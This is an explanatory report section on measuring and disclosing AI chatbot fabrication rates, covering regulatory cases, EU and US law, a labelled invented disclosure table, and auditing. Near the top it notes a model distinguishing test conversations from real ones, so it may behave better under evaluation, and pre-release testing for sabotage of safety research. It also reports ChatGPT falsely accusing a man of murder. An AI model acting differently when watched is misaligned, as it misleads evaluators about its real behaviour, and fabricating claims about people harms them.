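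A company can also test a different model from the one it releases. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by using an internal version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Outsiders who test the released model avoid this problem.

Outside testing also has limits. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Opus 5 could distinguish real conversations from artificial copies of them 95% of the time when asked to pick between the two. Outsiders who write artificial prompts are therefore more likely than a company that replays real conversations to see a model behave better than it does in normal use. The institute used its pre-release access to Opus 5 to test whether the model would sabotage safety research, not how often it fabricates facts.

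For now, company figures are reasonable evidence that a new model makes fewer errors than an old one on the same prompts, particularly when the difference is as large as the drop from o3 to gpt-5-thinking. They are much weaker evidence of how often users encounter errors. Only someone with access to user traffic can confirm that rate, although shared tests such as AA-Omniscience can be used to confirm how models rank.

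## Legal duties to disclose and the design of a disclosure

AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a hallucination rate and how to define it. Regulators have usually acted only when they thought a company couldn't support a figure it had advertised. The clearest example is a 2024 settlement in Texas over software that hospitals used to summarise patients' records.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

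Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatments for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals gave it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, which are equal. The state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). The two sides settled in September 2024, so no court ruled on the true rate.

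The meaning of the advertised rate depends on its denominator. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is a share of summaries, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it is a share of claims, and each summary contains 50 claims, the limit rises to 2,700 severe hallucinations.

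Either version would take a lot of work to prove. If the claim is stated as a share of summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them, as explained earlier. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one full-time reviewer. Software could do most of the checking, but the company would then have to show that the software rarely misses a severe error.

The settlement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise under the state's consumer-protection law. Whenever Pieces advertises a metric about its AI's output, it must define the metric and explain how the company calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces must also give hospitals documentation covering each product's intended use, its known limitations and how inaccurate output could harm patients.

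The settlement doesn't set a maximum hallucination rate or require Pieces to publish its rate. If the company stopped advertising metrics, it would have none to define, but it would still have to give hospitals the documentation.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. It paid no penalty, although the Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). The company also pointed out that the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, so Pieces had built its own. The lack of a common scale makes the definition more important, because a hospital can't interpret a "severe" rate if only the seller knows which errors are severe.

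### Later cases about accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, brought a similar case against Workado in April 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose text found it 53% accurate, little better than guessing. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic text. If so, the tool might have been much more accurate on essays than on the blog posts and other everyday writing that customers wanted to check. A fabrication rate can mislead in the same way if a provider measures it on one kind of prompt and advertises it for all prompts.

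The FTC also objected that Workado lacked adequate evidence for the 98% claim when it made it, according to the Federal Register (2025), so the complaint didn't depend on proving the figure false. The FTC announced that, under the final order, the company may advertise the effectiveness of its detection products only if it already has "competent and reliable evidence", which it must keep. The company must also file compliance reports for four years.

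Pieces still appears to be the only US case about an advertised hallucination rate, and other US cases are less relevant to fabrication. The FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay concerned a service advertised as a "robot lawyer". The FTC's settlement with the sales-software company Air AI covered alleged misstatements about performance, but the complaint mainly concerned promises about earnings and refunds.

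The Italian Competition Authority (2026) investigated the chatbot providers DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI over whether they warned users enough about hallucinations. It closed the cases without finding an infringement after the companies made binding commitments. They agreed to show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to warn customers before they register or pay. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations. The companies had 120 days to comply before they risked fines, according to The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*.

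Users learn from these warnings that errors happen, but not how often. The same warning could appear under a chatbot that fabricates in 1% of its answers or one that fabricates in 30%. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* notes that DeepSeek displayed a generic notice before the investigation. The commitments therefore mainly made the warning more specific and harder to miss.

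The FTC has since suggested that hallucinations are not a priority in themselves. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a draft policy statement (FTC, 2026) about AI companies that secretly steer their products' answers towards ideological goals. The draft treats inaccuracies caused by the limits of the technology as generally less troubling, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). It also states that a disclosure must be prominent enough to change what consumers expect, and that fine print is not enough.

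*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), from the law firm ZwillGen, objects that the draft misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system. A law about fabrication rates would face the same difficulty unless it defined "fabrication."

### What current law requires

None of the main EU or US provisions requires a provider to publish a fabrication rate. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Article 15 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it.

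High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. A general chatbot usually isn't one, unless a provider builds it into a product for such a purpose. The Act leaves the choice of metric largely open. The seller of a tool that ranks job applicants might report how often its rankings match those of experienced recruiters, without ever counting the invented qualifications in the tool's written summaries. The instructions containing the reported figure go to the organisations that use the system, so job applicants may never see it.

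These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in other products.

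Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it. For the most powerful models, the documentation must include evaluation results. A provider could include a fabrication rate in these results, but the Act doesn't specifically require one. The only summary every provider must publish is of its training data.

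The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected, so people can invoke it when a model generates false statements about them. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the regulation. The first, in 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it along with other information about the person. The second, in 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who ChatGPT falsely said had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer also included true details about him, such as his home town.

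OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes probably doesn't satisfy this duty. A task force of European data-protection authorities concluded in 2024 that such warnings help prevent misunderstanding but aren't enough to comply with the accuracy principle. A published rate wouldn't be enough either, because the Norwegian man's complaint would be just as strong if ChatGPT fabricated in one answer in a million.

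The main US guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) lists "confabulation" among 12 risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. It suggests that developers check the sources and citations in a model's output before release and during use, and advises against judging a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. It doesn't prescribe a formula, a threshold or publication of results.

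### Bills introduced in 2026

Congress is considering several transparency bills. Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The bill's long title, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *H. R. 8094* (2026), refers to public information about training data and algorithms. Under the bill, the FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules and would run a central website for the disclosures, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026).

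A Senate bill on consumer transparency for chatbots went to the commerce committee in July (PolicySoup, *Establish consumer transparency and protection requirements for artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026). In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford proposed another bill, which would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The same four senators had earlier compared system cards to nutrition labels in a letter to AI companies, released by the Office of Senator Britt.

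The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It sorts the provisions of the leading bills under 19 headings, most of which concern children, emotional dependence, dangerous content or privacy. The headings include independent audits, testing and transparency reports, but none covers accuracy or fabrication.

So far, none of these bills appears to require providers to disclose a fabrication rate. The federal rules under the House bill could add that requirement later, and the EU's declared accuracy metrics could include a fabrication rate for some products. In either case, someone would have to decide what a provider must disclose.

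### A disclosure filled in

The Texas settlement requires a definition and a method, a good start, but it leaves a provider much freedom. The next table uses invented numbers to describe a test of an imaginary chatbot. Its last column shows how a provider could make its product look better by omitting each field.

| Field | Invented entry | What a provider could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A specific fact, source or quotation with no basis in the world or in the cited source. Garbled references count. Outdated facts and ordinary mistakes don't | Count only sources that are wholly invented |
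| Denominator | Answers, meaning all replies except abstentions. The results also give rates per reply and per claim | Pick whichever unit gives the lowest rate |
| Prompts | 10,000 random factual questions that users asked in October 2026. Such questions make up 40% of conversations | Test on easy questions |
| Model and settings | Example Assistant 3.1 with the free app's system prompt and default reasoning effort | Report the best result from the most expensive setting |
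| Tools | Every prompt run twice, with web search off and on | Quote the rate with search for customers who don't have it |
| Grader | A model from another developer, with its errors stated in the results | Use a grader that misses fabrications |
| Human labels | Two people independently marked 1,000 random answers from each mode, with a kappa of 0.80. A third settled disagreements | Rely on the grader alone |
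| Severity | "Severe" if acting on the fabrication could injure someone or cost them more than $1,000 | Call most fabrications minor |
| Date | Tested 2–6 November 2026. Expires if the model, system prompt or search tool changes | Keep advertising an old rate |
| Outside check | An independent laboratory drew the prompts and re-marked 300 answers from each mode | Discard prompts that went badly |

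The results need separate columns for the two modes. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and all the numbers are again invented.

| Result | Memory only | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions, of 10,000 replies | 20% | 6% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 12.1% (10.9–13.4%) | 4.2% (3.2–5.2%) |
| All replies with a fabrication | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Fabricated claims, of all claims | 3.3% (2.6–4.0%) | 0.6% (0.4–0.8%) |
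| Answers with a severe fabrication | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) | 0.6% (0.2–1.3%) |
| Replies that answer without any error | 61% | 83% |
| Checkable claims per answer | 8 | 11 |
| Fabricated answers the grader caught | 108 of 120 | 32 of 40 |
| Other answers the grader wrongly flagged | 26 of 880 | 29 of 960 |

The main rates combine the grader's verdicts with the human labels by the PPI++ method described earlier. With search on, people found fabrications in 4.0% of the 1,000 answers they marked, while the grader flagged 6.1% of them. The grader also flagged 6.5% of the 8,400 answers that nobody marked by hand. Given its error rate, its verdicts deserve a weight of about 0.46, so the estimate is

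4.0% + 0.46 × (6.5% − 6.1%) = 4.2%

If the provider had relied on the grader alone, it would have reported a rate about half as high again.

Both modes use the same prompts, so the difference between the columns comes from search. The rate per reply is the fairer comparison because the chatbot abstains less often when it can search. That rate falls by 60%, while the rate per answer falls by about two-thirds. To get a rate for the whole product, the provider would have to test each mode on the questions people use it for and weight the results by how often people use that mode.

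A provider should also split the search column according to whether the search found enough information. Suppose it found enough for 850 of the hand-marked answers, and 17 of those (2.0%) contained a fabrication. For the other 150 it found too little, and 23 of those (15.3%) contained one. A company that plans to connect the chatbot to its own well-organised archive would learn more from the 2.0% than from the average.

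Marking the answers by hand takes the most work. If the two markers each spend 15 minutes on an answer, 2,000 answers take 1,000 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. A company with millions of users could easily manage this. It would be a burden for a start-up, which could mark fewer answers and publish wider intervals.

### Objections to required disclosure

A single number can mislead. The provider in the example could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.6%, either per claim or for severe fabrications with search on, while a customer who uses the model without search gets a fabrication in 12.1% of answers. Publishing the whole table helps researchers and large buyers, but most people will remember only the number in the advertisement. A regulator could therefore choose a standard rate and require any advertisement that quotes a different one to show the standard rate beside it.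 The best candidate is probably the share of answers with at least one fabrication at the default setting, because most users act on whole answers and never change the settings.

Companies might also train their models to pass the test. This is a serious problem if the test uses a fixed list of questions, but much less of one if an outsider draws new prompts from real conversations each time. A company can then improve its model's rate mainly by reducing fabrication on the kinds of questions people ask.

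It could still lower the fabrication rate in less useful ways, by abstaining more often, writing shorter answers or replacing exact dates with vague ones. The abstention rate and the number of checkable claims per answer would reveal these changes. If the fabrication rate halved while the number of claims per answer fell from eight to three, a buyer would know to read some answers before trusting the improvement. The table would not show that a model had stopped mentioning the most useful facts and kept the same number of trivial ones.

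Companies can also argue that their fabrication rates aren't comparable because their customers ask different things. A chatbot for lawyers may get more hard questions than one for the general public, and so have a higher rate even if it is equally reliable. A league table would then unfairly rank the legal chatbot's company lower.

The remedy is to publish two fabrication rates. One is measured on the product's own traffic, so its users know what to expect. The other is measured on a shared set of private questions, which all products answer under the same conditions, and is suitable for ranking them. Neither should replace the other. Agreeing on the shared questions would take time, but companies already quote favorable results from common tests.

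The objection about liability is harder to answer. In the US, the companies punished or restricted in the Texas and Workado cases had both advertised a number. A company that publishes no number avoids that risk, even if its product fabricates more. An honest rate could also help someone who sues, because it proves the company knew how often its product fabricated.

The size of this risk depends on the kind of liability. Where a claimant has to prove carelessness, a company that measured its fabrication rate and clearly warned customers may be in a better position than one that never measured it. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, describes a stricter bill that would treat chatbots as consumer products and could hold providers liable for harm even if they had taken all reasonable care. Under such a rule, publishing a rate would add less to a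 company's legal risk, because the claimant wouldn't need to show what the company knew. Warning customers would also protect the company less.

Compulsory disclosure would remove part of the problem, since competitors could no longer stay silent. A law could also protect companies that follow the prescribed method and keep their evidence, so that a rate that later proves somewhat wrong isn't treated as deception. The protection shouldn't cover harm caused by the fabrications themselves, or companies could easily escape responsibility for that harm by publishing a high fabrication rate.

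### Who should do the measuring

A company's own report is the quickest and cheapest option, but the company's interest in a low rate can distort the result without anyone being dishonest. For example, a team that reviews its definition of fabrication only when the rate looks too high will end up with a low rate, even if each change is defensible.

Many campaigners want outside audits to be compulsory. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued in a letter to Senate leaders that audits of AI models must be both mandatory and independent. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), described the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward, but one that goes only as far as the companies allow. It is mainly about catastrophic risks, but the argument applies at least as well to fabrication, because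 a company's sales depend directly on what such an audit finds.

An auditor can check a company's marking without repeating the whole test. If 12% of answers contain a fabrication but the company's markers recorded only 8%, an auditor who re-marked 300 random answers would expect to find about 12 fabrications that the company had missed, easily enough to cast doubt on its figure. It matters even more that the auditor draws the prompts, because careful marking can't correct for difficult questions that somebody has removed from the sample.

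It is harder to make an audit independent than to make it accurate. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, as the Texas settlement allows Pieces to do, the auditor has a reason to please the company. A regulator could instead assign auditors and bill the companies. Auditors would also have to read private conversations, so they should probably work on the company's own systems and take away only the results. Deleting personal details from the conversations first protects users, but it can make a correct answer look fabricated, as OpenAI suspected happened in its own simulation.

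Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by researchers from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions to let outsiders report AI flaws, including hallucinations. At present, people either email the developer privately or complain on social media, and neither reliably gets a flaw fixed.

The proposal has three parts. A standard form would record each flaw in enough detail for others to reproduce it. Companies would promise not to sue or ban people who investigate their products in good faith. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would publish known flaws, pass them to every developer that might be affected, and track the repairs. The center could be especially useful because models trained on similar data often share the same flaws.

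That form would need some changes to cover fabrications. A model may invent a court case on one attempt and decline to answer on the next, so the report should state how many times the person asked and how often the model fabricated. A developer can also teach a model that one case doesn't exist without making it less likely to invent others, so anyone checking a fix should ask about similar cases that nobody has reported.

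Such reports, like the counts of court cases, can't supply a rate, but they can improve the measurements used to estimate one. In November 2026 Stanford HAI announced a project that used documented hallucination cases to calibrate software for detecting AI-written text, and then tracked the use of AI in four state court systems. If the detectors are accurate, such work could estimate how many court filings lawyers prepare with AI, one of the numbers missing from the tally of fabricated citations. Reports can also reveal types of question that a random sample is likely to miss. An auditor could add those to the next test as a separate group and weight them by how often users ask them.
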